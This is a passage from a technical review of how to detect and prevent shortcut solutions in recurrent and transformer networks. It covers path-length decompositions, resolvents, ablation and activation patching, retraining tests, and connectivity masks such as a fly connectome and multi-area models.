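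How much $K_0$ contributes to the output also depends on the inputs. If a cue of size 1 stays on for five steps, the example network's output is 3.89, and 26% of that comes from the present input. If the cue ends before the response, $K_0$ contributes nothing, however large it is. Comparing the matrices therefore requires first multiplying them by inputs from real trials.

A leak complicates the sorting, because activity can then persist without crossing any recurrent connection. With $\delta$ as the simulation step divided by the time constant, a linear leaky network has

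$$K_\ell = \delta\, W_{out} \big[ (1-\delta) I + \delta W_{rec} \big]^\ell W_{in} \qquad (\ell \geq 1).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves activity unchanged. Multiplying out the bracket gives paths with zero to $\ell$ recurrent crossings. With the values Soo and colleagues used, $\delta$ is 0.05. Suppose the recurrent weights reproduce a pattern of activity exactly, so the network holds it indefinitely. After 20 steps, or 100 ms, 36% of that pattern is a leftover trace that has crossed no recurrent connection, 38% has crossed one, and 26% has crossed two or more. A researcher can isolate the trace by recalculating $K_\ell$ with $W_{rec}$ set to zero.

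### Recovering the map from the weights

The networks that Sharma and colleagues trained provide a test of path counting, because the best solution to each task is known. Each network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. The inputs formed four groups, or modules, of four, and each input was a noisy sample of its module's value, repeated over five time steps. After the last step the network had to report one of four things:

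- **Averaging:** the value of each module.
- **Subtraction:** the separate values behind a set of running totals.
- **Addition:** the running totals of the module values.
- **Multiplication:** the running products of the module values.

Sharma and colleagues trained ten networks on each task and summarised each one with a resolvent, a weighted sum over paths of every length. They placed all the weights in one matrix $W$, divided it by its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{max}$, and added its powers:

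$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{L+1} \left( \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_{max}} W \right)^k, \qquad \alpha = 0.8.$$

$L$ is the number of time steps. The sum starts at two hops, the shortest route from input to output in these networks, and stops at $L+1$ because a signal on a longer path could not reach the output within the trial. The part of $R$ that links inputs to outputs is a sum of the matrices $K_\ell$, each multiplied by $(\alpha/\lambda_{max})^{\ell+2}$.

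For the three linear tasks, the best input-output map comes from Bayesian regression and is averaged over the time steps. For multiplication, the map is the average derivative of each output with respect to each module. The table shows how closely the resolvent and the raw recurrent weights match these maps.

| Task | Correlation with the resolvent | Correlation with the recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
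| Averaging | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The contrast between the resolvent's map and the raw recurrent weights is less impressive than it looks. Hidden units have no natural order, so the third hidden unit need not correspond to the third input. Renumbering the hidden units would rearrange the recurrent matrix but leave the resolvent's map unchanged. The recurrent matrix also omits the input weights and the readout, which every route from input to output needs. It would be fairer to compare the resolvent's map with the two-hop product $W_{out} W_{in}$, which might do almost as well on the averaging task, where the input has the same structure at every step.

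The same problem limits the resolvent as a test for shortcuts. Suppose a network ignored the first four samples and averaged only the last one within each module. Its resolvent would be proportional to $W_{out} W_{in}$, which has the right block structure, so its correlation with the best map would be close to 1. The network would make larger errors because it averaged fewer samples, but we could not tell from the correlation that it had bypassed its recurrent weights. To detect the shortcut, we have to separate the terms of the resolvent's sum by path length.

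Scaling the paths can also hide a shortcut. In the two-unit example, $\lambda_{max}$ is 0.5, so each extra recurrent hop multiplies a path's weight in the resolvent by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. Lag 0 supplies 26% of the unscaled total over five lags but only 10% of the resolvent. When $\lambda_{max}$ is above 0.8, the resolvent understates the older inputs instead. The separate matrices $K_\ell$ already give the size of each contribution, so finding a shortcut requires neither the scaling nor the sum.

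In a second test, Sharma and colleagues examined each path length in the sum separately. They changed the averaging task so that the informative signal arrived only at the last, third-last and fifth-last steps, with pure noise at the two steps between. The signal should therefore travel along paths of two, four and six hops. The maps for those lengths showed the expected module structure, which largely disappeared in the maps for three and five hops.

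Two hidden units are enough for a recurrent network to switch off alternate lags in this way. Suppose the units excite each other with weight 1 and have no self-connections, and one of them both receives the input and drives the output. A pulse returns to that unit every second step, so the contributions at lags 0 to 4 are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1.

A weak trace of the block structure remained at three and five hops in the trained networks. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to paths of every length crossing the same recurrent weights. They add that the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, can be zero at a noise step even where the weights contain a route. This can happen only in a nonlinear network, because in a linear one the derivative at lag $\ell$ is $K_\ell$ itself, so any remaining structure at a noise step means that noise is reaching the output.

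### Overlaps in low-rank networks

Some recurrent networks have so simple a structure that a few numbers replace the whole series of matrices. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of $N$ units whose recurrent weights are a random matrix plus a structured part. In the simplest case the structured part has rank one:

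$$P_{ij} = \frac{m_i\, n_j}{N}.$$

The vector $n$ determines which patterns of activity enter the recurrent loop, and $m$ is the pattern the loop produces. When the network receives a constant input pattern $I$, the average input to the units settles at $\kappa m + I$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the activity overlaps with $n$. The activity therefore lies, on average, in the plane that $m$ and $I$ span. If $\kappa$ is zero, the network only passes on the input pattern.

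An output with readout weights $w$ can draw on this activity in two ways. It can overlap with $m$, which carries what the recurrent loop produces, or it can overlap with $I$, which is the input itself. Without the random part and the nonlinearity, the equations can be solved for the steady output $z$:

$$z = \frac{w \cdot I}{N} + \frac{w \cdot m}{N} \cdot \frac{n \cdot I}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - n \cdot m / N}.$$

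The first term is the direct path. The second is the recurrent route, which is zero if the readout is orthogonal to $m$ or the input is orthogonal to $n$. Its last factor sums all further passes around the loop, each of which multiplies the signal by $n \cdot m/N$. The formula holds as long as this overlap is below 1.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic ruled out the direct path by assumption, drawing the readout weights at random and independently of the inputs. This makes the two nearly orthogonal in a large network. If the entries of both vectors have a typical size of 1, the chance overlap $w \cdot I/N$ is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.1 for 100 units and 0.02 for 3,500, the size of one network they simulated. In a trained network, an overlap well above this baseline suggests that the readout picks up the input directly.

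Nothing in training keeps that overlap small. The gradient for a readout weight is proportional to its unit's activity, which contains $I$ from the first step. If the readout is trainable, training therefore moves $w$ towards the input pattern before the recurrent loop has learned anything.

In Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's simplest task, the network must respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B. It does this with $m = w$ and $n = I^A$, so that A enters the loop and the loop drives the output. They note that such a simple task does not in principle need a recurrent network. Setting $w = I^A$ with no recurrent weights would also solve it, which a designer could miss.

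In the recurrent solution, the activity in response to A spreads over two dimensions, $I^A$ and $m$, while the response to B stays along $I^B$. In the shortcut, each response stays along its own input pattern. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also predict that, in the recurrent solution, neurons that contribute strongly to the main patterns of the response to A are more strongly connected to one another than average. An experimenter who could record both activity and connections could look for this in an animal, although the effect would be weak if most of the connectivity were random.

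However, a network with a large recurrent term can still have a short memory. In a task that required detecting whether the average of a noisy input was above a threshold, the overlap between $n$ and $m$ set both the threshold and the time over which the network averaged. Tuning the overlap can make that time arbitrarily long, but in the simulated network it was about as long as a single unit's time constant. The recurrent loop in that network produced the sudden jump between two states that the task needed, but did very little averaging.

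The overlaps need careful interpretation when the units differ. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, a 2023 paper, shows that separate groups of units can pass different inputs to the readout even though their responses to those inputs look statistically identical. The groups differ in how their units' input weights correlate with their output weights. Analyzing activity alone would miss these groups, but listing the product that each unit contributes to $w \cdot I$ would show them.

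A small correlation is also no guarantee of a small contribution. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, write the output as

$$z = \rho\, \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the readout weights and the activity $x$, and the bars denote the length of a vector. A correlation of 0.05 with readout weights of length 20 gives the same output as a perfect correlation with weights of length 1. In networks trained to produce a rotating signal, small readout weights led to outputs that the two largest patterns of activity reproduced almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). With large readout weights the two largest patterns explained almost none of the output ($R^2 = 0.005$), and eight were needed for a good fit. Schuessler and colleagues add that standard software starts training with large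 readout weights. A search for shortcuts should therefore use the unnormalised product $w \cdot I$, because a direct path can carry the whole answer through a component of activity that looks negligible.

### The direct path through a transformer

The same expansion works in a transformer because each layer adds its result to a running total, the *residual stream*, instead of replacing it. The total starts with the embedding, a vector that represents the current token. An unembedding matrix turns the final total into logits, the scores for every possible next token, so the embedding itself reaches the output whatever the layers add.

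Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, multiplied out all the routes in small transformers without feed-forward layers. Leaving out normalisation, a model with one attention layer gives

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\, x_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \leq t} A^h_{ts}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, x_s.$$

$W_E$ and $W_U$ are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and $x_s$ indicates the token at position $s$. Each attention head $h$ moves information from position $s$ to position $t$ with strength $A^h_{ts}$ and transforms it with $W^h_{OV}$.

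The term $W_U W_E$ is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can learn at most which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It corresponds to $K_0$ in a recurrent network and, like $K_0$, carries no information about earlier cues.

In a hybrid model, the shortcut around the recurrent memory therefore runs through the attention terms. Linear attention can also be written as a sum over earlier tokens, with weights calculated from its feature vectors, so a researcher could compare how much the attention window and the recurrent state contribute at each distance. This is harder than for a linear RNN because the weights change with the text.

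Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length contributed to a two-layer model's predictions by freezing its attention patterns. They ran the model once and recorded every pattern. On the next run, they forced the model to use the recorded patterns and saved the heads' outputs without adding them to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. On the following run, they added the saved outputs, which allowed paths through one head, and so on. The change in prediction error from one run to the next measured the value of each path length. In this model, paths through two heads in succession added little.

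Because the attention patterns were frozen, this result misses any influence one head has on where another attends. The same model contained *induction heads*, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it. Where they attend depends on the output of an earlier head. Counting paths with attention held fixed can therefore make a step look unimportant even though a later step could not work without it.

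### Where the weights mislead

Nonlinear units create a similar difficulty in an RNN. With $\phi$ restored, the effect of a small change in an input $\ell$ steps back is

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial u_{t-\ell}} = W_{out} D_t\, W_{rec} D_{t-1} \cdots W_{rec} D_{t-\ell}\, W_{in} \qquad (\ell \geq 1),$$

where each $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the units at that step. If every slope is 1, this is the linear result. If the units are ReLUs, a slope is 0 whenever the unit is silent, and every path through that unit closes.

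Suppose unit b in the two-unit example is a ReLU with a constant input of $-2$, and the network's input stays between 0 and 1. Unit a can never exceed 2, so it can send b at most 1.2, which is too little to activate it. The weights therefore show a route of strength 0.6 at lag 1 even though no signal passes along it.

A large lag-0 term can also be misleading in a nonlinear network, because earlier inputs may control it. For example, an earlier context cue might silence some units and leave others active, which would determine whether the current stimulus reaches the output. The stimulus would still take the two-hop path, but the network would depend on its recurrent memory of the cue. Setting the recurrent weights to zero would reveal this dependence, which can't be seen from the size of $K_0$.

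In the multiplication task, one module's effect on a product depends on the values of the others, which are positive as often as negative. These effects cancel when averaged over trials, leaving only the first module's influence on its own output. The resolvent's correlation of 0.92 on this task is with this averaged map, which omits the multiplications, so it doesn't show how the networks multiplied.

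Large recurrent weights do not show that a route is in use either. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained 20 networks of 100 units on each of two tasks, context-dependent integration and sine wave generation. They split each recurrent matrix into components and rebuilt it from the largest ones. Their example networks needed 88 components for integration and 86 for sine wave generation to bring the error within four times its original level.

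The error did not fall steadily as Krause and colleagues added components, and in one network adding the 61st made some trials end in the wrong answer. The size of a component was a poor guide to its importance. They then ranked directions by how much removing them changed the next step of activity, measured at states the network visits during the task. With this ranking, 15 directions were enough for integration and 29 for sine waves. Directions chosen using random states worked much worse.

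Much of the recurrent matrix in these networks was thus unnecessary for the task. The size of the recurrent matrix can also be misleading when a network has learned a shortcut. Training usually starts from random recurrent weights, and if a direct path removes the error early, those weights may hardly change. A network that bypasses its recurrent part can therefore end up with a recurrent matrix of ordinary size, full of untrained routes. Comparing each $K_\ell$ with its value before training would show whether training had changed the recurrent routes.

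Paths with opposite signs cause a different problem. Suppose unit a also excites a third unit, c, with the same self-weight and connection strength as b, and the output reads c with weight $-1$. The routes through b and c cancel exactly, so together they have no effect on the output. Adding up absolute path strengths would suggest a strong recurrent contribution, while the signed sum is zero at every lag. The signed sum gives the correct effect on the output, but it doesn't show that removing b alone would change the output substantially.

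Cancellation on this scale occurs in trained language models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a single-author preprint, Oskin (2026) writes a predicted token's logit as a sum of contributions from individual feed-forward units and attention channels. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net result. A prediction seemed to depend on thousands of components when measured against the absolute total, but it depended on dozens when measured against the net. Oskin counts the direct path from the embeddings separately from this sum, so anyone looking for that shortcut has to add it back.

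Later layers can also remove what earlier layers add. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced the output of one early attention head through a four-layer transformer. Six of the eight heads in a later layer wrote the opposite of that output, and together they removed about 90% of it.

Multiplying the early head's output directly by the unembedding matrix does not account for this erasure. For a sentence about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", this method made the head appear to help the model choose "bottom". The apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence. They recommend checking such attributions by changing activations inside the model.

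### Cutting the path and freezing the recurrence

If $K_0$ suggests a shortcut, an experimenter can remove the direct path from the trained network and observe the effect. Setting $W_{dir}$ to zero removes explicit input-to-output weights. The two-hop path is harder to remove because it shares its input and readout weights with every recurrent route, so deleting them would disconnect the whole network.

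The path can still be cut without deleting anything. At each step, calculate a second copy of the hidden activity that lacks the current input, and use only that copy for the output:

$$o_t^{cut} = W_{out}\, \phi(W_{rec}\, h_{t-1} + b) + c.$$

The real hidden state still receives all its inputs and evolves as before. In a linear network this removes exactly $K_0$ and leaves every other lag unchanged. Janiak and colleagues applied the same idea to their transformer by subtracting one head's output from the input to particular later heads and leaving it in place everywhere else.

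The opposite test freezes the recurrent contribution. The simplest way is to set $W_{rec}$ to zero, but this may push the units into ranges they never occupied in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for analysing reward models, warns that setting activations to zero necessarily takes a network outside its normal conditions. A less disruptive method replaces $h_{t-1}$ with its average over many trials at the same time step, which keeps the units near their usual activity but removes what was specific to the trial. To leave the self-connections intact, one can use the averaged activity only with the off-diagonal weights.

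Together, the two tests separate four cases.

| What the network depends on | After cutting the direct path | After freezing the recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | fails | still works |
| Recurrence only | still works | fails |
| Both, for different parts of the answer | fails | fails |
| Either one, with the other as a backup | still works | still works |

The last case is easy to misread because removing either part alone makes it look idle. Only removing both exposes the redundancy. When Zeng and colleagues silenced a recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B, the later attention layers provided this kind of backup.

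A more informative version, called *activation patching*, copies activity between trials instead of averaging it, as Zeng and colleagues did when they moved a recurrent state from one prompt to another. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas copying a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Each of two redundant routes is sufficient without being necessary.

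The same guide advises against relying only on all-or-nothing scores such as accuracy. For example, in the three-weight network that started from small weights, the direct path supplied 93.5% of the output. If an output counts as correct whenever its sign is right, removing the two-hop path leaves accuracy at 100%, and so does removing the direct path if there is no noise. Measuring the size of the output would distinguish the two cases.

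No single intervention is conclusive in a large model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for four results together: patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Oskin's experiments include a control for the replacement test. Keeping eight chosen components at one position and setting all the others there to zero was enough to produce the same token, but keeping eight random components did not produce it in any of 115 predictions. A claim that a direct path is sufficient would likewise be more convincing if a random path of similar strength failed to produce the same behaviour.

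### Reliance and necessity

Cutting a path after training shows whether that network relies on it, but not whether the task requires it, because the rest of the network developed with the path in place. To find out whether the task requires the path, a researcher has to train new networks without it.

These questions have opposite answers for the three-weight network. Cutting its direct weight after training reduces the output from 1 to 0.065, so the trained network relies on that weight almost completely. But the task does not require it, because a new network trained without the direct weight would solve the task perfectly using the two-hop path.

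The same problem arises in measuring which pixels an image classifier needs. Removing pixels lowers accuracy, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the classifier may be failing simply because it has never seen that kind of picture. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the supposedly important pixels from every picture and trains new classifiers on what is left, five times for each condition. The 2021 paper applied ROAR to small photographs and found that, for three ways of ranking pixels, classifiers kept their accuracy when trained with up to 70% of the top-ranked pixels removed.

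*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ablation measures one particular model, whereas retraining measures a series of new ones and so reveals more about the data. Retraining can also miss the importance of inputs that contain the same information, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, as the 2018 paper notes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that retraining scores have a persistent bias related to how blurred a map of important pixels is.

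Redundancy matters just as much when a path is removed. Networks trained without $W_{dir}$ can still use the two-hop path through shared units. If they do, good performance shows only that one shortcut can replace another. The researcher has to recalculate $K_0$ for the new networks and check their self-connections before attributing their performance to the recurrent part.

Several experiments on laboratory tasks have addressed either reliance or necessity. Khona and colleagues tested reliance by switching off units in a trained pool. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing necessity, because their restricted networks had to learn without excitatory-to-excitatory connections. Ghosh and Goodman used feedforward networks to test whether a network needs any loop to solve the mazes.

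If even one network retrained without a path learns the task, the path is unnecessary. If none does, either the task requires the path or training failed to find a solution that exists. The leaky networks of Soo and colleagues, for instance, failed on delay tasks that a recurrent network can in principle solve. Failure is therefore stronger evidence that the task requires the path when a calculation supports the same conclusion, as in the delayed cue task.

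## Which architectural constraints make the intended pathway necessary?

Researchers can close a shortcut before training starts by choosing which units receive the input, which drive the output and which may connect to one another. This works whatever the starting weights and the training algorithm, because training can't route inputs along a path that doesn't exist. But closing one short path usually leaves another that is only slightly longer, and the longer one may not involve any loop.

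### Separate populations and a masked matrix

The basic constraint has three parts. The designer leaves out $W_{dir}$, divides the hidden units into populations with different jobs, and fixes some of the recurrent weights between those populations at zero. An input population $I$ alone receives the input, an output population $O$ alone feeds the readout, and auxiliary units $A$ do neither. If $W_{OI}$ stands for the weights from $I$ to $O$, and so on, then

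$$W_{rec} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{II} & W_{IA} & W_{IO} \\ W_{AI} & W_{AA} & W_{AO} \\ W_{OI} & W_{OA} & W_{OO} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} B \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{out} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & C \end{pmatrix}.$$

A *mask*, which is a fixed pattern of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights throughout training, keeps the zeros in place.

The matrices $K_\ell$, which give the contribution of an input $\ell$ steps back, show what is left:

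$$K_0 = W_{out} W_{in} = 0, \qquad K_1 = C\, W_{OI}\, B.$$

The two-hop path through shared units is gone. The shortest remaining path has three hops: into $I$, across to $O$, and out. If the mask also sets $W_{OI}$ to zero, $K_1$ vanishes too, and the first contribution to reach the output is

$$K_2 = C\, W_{OA}\, W_{AI}\, B,$$

which takes four hops and passes through the auxiliary units. In a chain of $m$ populations that connect only to their neighbours, nothing reaches the output before lag $m-1$.

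Soo and colleagues separated the input and output populations to rule out pools of self-connected units, and made all the other units auxiliary. The separation does rule out such pools, because with a diagonal $W_{rec}$ no signal crosses from $I$ to $O$, so $W_{out} W_{rec}^{\,\ell} W_{in}$ is zero at every lag. As they put it, there must "at a minimum" be connections between the two populations. They add that this leads to meaningful solutions, which doesn't follow. Suppose every input unit has a self-weight of 1 and passes its activity to the output population, which has no recurrent connections of its own. Then $K_\ell = C\, W_{OI}\, B$ at every lag from 1 upwards. This network remembers a cue indefinitely, but its memory still consists of isolated units that sustain themselves, and it differs from the unconnected pool only in the extra step from input to output units.

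Excluding that solution requires further constraints. In the table, each row adds a constraint to those above it.

| Constraint | What it guarantees | What can still solve a task |
|---|---|---|
| No direct weights | No hop straight from input to output | Units that receive input and feed the readout |
| Separate input and output populations | At least one connection between units | A relay, with or without self-connected units |
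| No weights from $I$ to $O$ | At least two connections between units | A longer relay through the auxiliary units |
| No self-connections | No unit sustains itself | Two units that excite each other |
| No recurrent weight larger than 0.05 | At least 21 units must sustain a memory that doesn't fade | A fading memory in fewer units |

The last row is based on a short calculation, not a published study. Suppose $n$ units sustain a memory. Without self-connections, each receives at most $n-1$ recurrent inputs from the others, so the absolute weights of those inputs add up to at most $0.05(n-1)$. If that sum is below 1, the difference in activity between a left cue and a right cue shrinks at every step. This holds for linear units and ReLUs, because neither amplifies a difference in its summed input. A lasting memory therefore needs at least 21 units. Of these constraints, only the cap on the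 weights forces a memory to involve a sizeable population, but it doesn't force the network to have a lasting memory if the task can be solved without one.

When delays are short, a leaky network can often carry a cue across them without a feedback loop. With the 100 ms time constant that Soo and colleagues used, a brief input that crosses from $I$ to $O$ once has its strongest effect on the output after about 100 ms. After 500 ms, the effect is still 8% of its peak, compared with 0.6% for the leftover activity in a single unit. Each further relay delays the peak by about 100 ms, so a chain of five populations with no loops responds most strongly 400 ms after the cue. Adding populations to force the signal through more units can therefore create a delay line, which holds the cue for a fixed time without feedback. Lengthening the task's delay is a better safeguard, because a delay line would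 need about 40 relays to span four seconds.

### The wiring of a fly

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used the connectome of an adult male fruit fly as the mask. This map of the fly's neurons and their connections has 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million directed connections. Training could change the strength of each connection but couldn't add new ones, and the input and readout weights stayed fixed.

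In their language task, the network first receives one or two simulated sensations in the fly's legs, for example strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another. It then receives a question, one word at a time, and has to describe the sensations. The sensations enter through 2,837 sensory neurons, the words through 1,024 token-input neurons, and the answer comes from 1,024 output neurons. No neuron belongs to more than one of these sets, so $K_0$ is zero before, during and after training.

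Cho and colleagues scored each network using a scene of two events, the same scene with the events in reverse order, and a description of each. A network succeeded only if both correct pairings of scene and description were more probable than both incorrect ones, which happens by chance one time in six. They compared the fly's wiring with rewired graphs that kept each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections but changed nearly all of its partners. They also trained separate networks to add two numbers with a sum of up to 100.

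| Measure | Fly wiring | Rewired graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Language score, average of four placements | 61.59% | 44.17% |
| Accuracy on unseen additions | 92.77% | 67.93% |
| Mean shortest distance, token input to output | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Mean shortest distance, sensory input to output | 2.55 | 1.38 |
| Connections that also run in reverse | 29.9% | 0.5% |

The distances count connections between neurons and leave out the hops into and out of the network. They show that separating the input and output sets achieves little in a large, richly connected graph. An average distance of 1.51 means that at least 49% of the output neurons receive a connection directly from a token-input neuron. This isn't surprising, since a neuron receives 153 connections on average and about one neuron in 160 is a token input.

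Reciprocal connections might explain the fly wiring's better score in the table just as well as the longer route it forces sensory signals to take. Rewiring changes much besides the length of that route, and it removes almost all reciprocal connections. Two neurons that excite each other form the smallest loop that can hold a memory between units. The language task needs such a memory because a neuron's own activity halves at each update, and even a four-word question takes at least 16 updates. Without support from recurrent connections, less than one part in 65,000 of the original sensory activity would remain by the end of the question. The graph has only 101 self-connections, so almost all of that support has to come from other neurons.

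The addition task is further evidence against crediting the longer route for the advantage of the fly's wiring. Cho and colleagues placed the task's inputs and outputs at randomly chosen neurons, much as they did with the tokens, so the shortest distances were probably similar in the two kinds of graph. Yet the fly's wiring led by 24.8 percentage points on the addition task, compared with 17.4 on the language task. The theory of competing paths also gives no reason to expect a longer route to help by itself, since a longer route slows learning.

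Cho and colleagues don't claim that distance explains the result. They suggest comparing the fly's wiring with rewired graphs that preserve reciprocity, communities or the lengths of sensory paths. It might be simpler to delete only the direct connections from the input sets to the output neurons and retrain. By a rough estimate based on the average number of connections, a rewired graph has about 3,600 of these, or 0.014% of the total, so removing them would leave most of its other properties unchanged.

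The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The gap in language scores was 26.4 points at the placement of token and output neurons that Cho and colleagues used to develop their method, and 11.6 to 16.3 points at the other three placements. None of 20 rewired graphs matched the fly's score at the first placement, but the study used only one fly's wiring. One of the four addition runs on that wiring reached 78.8%, while the others exceeded 95%. Cho and colleagues also cite a study of the fly visual system in which a similar advantage largely disappeared when the networks shared their starting weights and the comparison graphs preserved the numbers of connections.

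A fully connected network with the same number of recurrent weights scored only 8.7% on the language task. It had 5,058 units instead of 166,700, and each type of sensation entered through one unit instead of more than a hundred on average. These differences could explain the low score on their own, so the result isn't clear evidence that the network's unmasked direct connections from input to output units hurt its performance.

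### Bottlenecks between areas

Neuroscientists also use masks to divide a network into modules that stand for areas of the brain. Kleinman, Chandrasekaran and Kao (2021), in *A mechanistic multi-area recurrent network model of decision-making*, built networks with three areas. The input enters Area 1, the readout comes from Area 3, and connections between areas exist only between neighbours. If $W_{ij}$ denotes the weights from Area $j$ to Area $i$, the recurrent matrix is

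$$W_{rec} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{11} & W_{12} & 0 \\ W_{21} & W_{22} & W_{23} \\ 0 & W_{32} & W_{33} \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the earlier matrix with both blocks between $I$ and $O$ set to zero. The shortest path has four hops, and every signal has to pass through all three areas.

The connections between areas were also sparse. The main networks had about 10% of the possible forward connections and 5% of the possible feedback connections, in line with anatomical data from macaques. Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, a constraint that neuroscientists call *Dale's law*.

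The networks had to judge whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green and choose the target of that colour. The two targets swapped sides at random, so the networks needed both the checkerboard's main colour and the arrangement of the targets to work out the direction of the correct target, but they had to report only the direction. Kleinman and colleagues measured how accurately a decoder could recover each variable from each area's activity, where chance accuracy is 50%.

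| Variable | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 93% | 76% | 51% |
| Arrangement of targets | 99% | 87% | 54% |

Direction was decodable well above chance in all three areas, but colour had disappeared by the time the signal reached the output area.

Sparse connections alone don't explain the loss of colour information. If 80 excitatory units in one area connect to 80 in the next with a probability of 10%, about 640 connections remain, which is more than enough to carry two variables. When Kleinman and colleagues removed the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory units, colour could still be decoded from Area 3 with only 1% of the forward connections. Decoding accuracy fell to chance when the networks obeyed Dale's law, had at least three areas and had few forward connections from excitatory to inhibitory units. Networks with few units or a high learning rate were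 exceptions.

The later paper *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* (Kleinman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether colour is lost because recurrent activity within an area suppresses it or because the connections to the next area fail to pass it on. The evidence favoured the second explanation. If anything, recurrent activity in Area 1 amplified colour. The connections from Area 1 to Area 2 transmitted the activity pattern for direction more strongly than almost any other pattern, and the pattern for colour about as well as a random one. This selectivity developed during training, since the mask does not specify which variable should cross.

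The design thus determined the signal's route but not where the network did most of the computation. Area 1 already represented the direction. Area 3 received it as graded evidence and turned it into a choice, using two pools of excitatory units that suppressed each other through shared inhibitory units. Area 3 therefore did more than relay the signal, but it didn't combine colour with the arrangement of the targets. Networks without feedback between areas performed equally well, so the task didn't need a loop between areas. To make Area 3 combine the two inputs, a researcher would have to send one of them there directly.

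### Controllers without a memory of their own

A *memory-augmented* network keeps information outside its hidden units, in a separate store. Its controller receives the input, reads and changes the store, and produces the output. In a *neural stack*, the store is a pile of vectors, and the controller can access only the top. The controller adds and removes vectors by fractional amounts so that gradient descent can train these operations.

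The stack is now the intended pathway. If the controller is an RNN, though, it has a memory of its own, and may solve a task with short sequences while the stack stays idle. Its hidden state follows $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, u_t, r_{t-1})$, where $r_{t-1}$ is the vector it last read from the stack. The remedy is to make the controller feedforward by dropping its previous state:

$$h_t = f(u_t,\, r_{t-1}).$$

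The stack is now the network's only source of information about earlier inputs. If it stays empty, the output depends on the present input alone, and the network can do no better than chance on the delayed version of the cue task.

This is a stronger guarantee than separate populations provide, because no relay or leak can carry the cue. But it doesn't ensure that the network uses the stack *as a stack*. At every step, the controller can remove the old vector and add a new one that depends on it. The store then never holds more than one vector, and what the controller reads follows

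$$r_t = g(u_t,\, r_{t-1}),$$

which is the equation of an ordinary RNN with the vector as its hidden state. For checking whether brackets of a single kind balance, a running count in that vector is all the network needs. Success on such a task would show that the network used the store, but not that it used more than the top of it.

To make the deeper layers of the stack necessary, the designer has to keep a single vector too small for the task. Suppose the network must repeat 20 binary digits in reverse order, each vector contains two numbers, and noise leaves 100 distinguishable values for each number. One vector can then represent only 10,000 of the roughly one million possible sequences, so the network has to spread the digits over several vectors. An experimenter can test a trained network by deleting everything below the top of the stack before each step. If the output stays the same,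 the network is using the stack as a hidden state.

A feedforward controller has no memory of its own, so it has to use the stack to carry information between steps, but it also can't keep track of where it is in the task. When it reverses a list, its output has to depend on whether the list is still arriving. An input that turns on at the end of the list and stays on provides this information. Without one, the network has to store it on the stack along with the list.

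### The price of a constraint

Longer paths take longer to learn. In the simple linear model of a single path, with all weights starting at 0.1, the four-hop route through a three-area network would take about 20 times as long as a two-hop path to get halfway to its target. With weights starting at 0.5, it would take only about three times as long. The slowdown is probably also smaller in networks trained with Adam.

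There is little direct evidence on how much separate populations hinder training. Soo and colleagues' networks failed on two delay tasks and needed more than 34,000 training steps to learn another long task. But Soo and colleagues report no matching networks without the separation, and leaky networks are hard to train on long tasks anyway. For a later task that required tracking an unannounced rule across several trials, Soo and colleagues dropped the separation, and 67 of 100 networks learned the task with ordinary training.

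The two-hop path alone could not have solved that task, because the network could infer the current rule only from earlier feedback. Like Ghosh and Goodman's mazes, this kind of task can make a network use its memory even without a mask.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. In their main network, all 512 recurrent units received the input and fed the layers that chose an action, so input could always reach those layers without passing through the recurrent weights. On half of the trials, a cue signalled when the agent was in the zone. On the other half, the agent had to estimate its position by adding up its speed over time.

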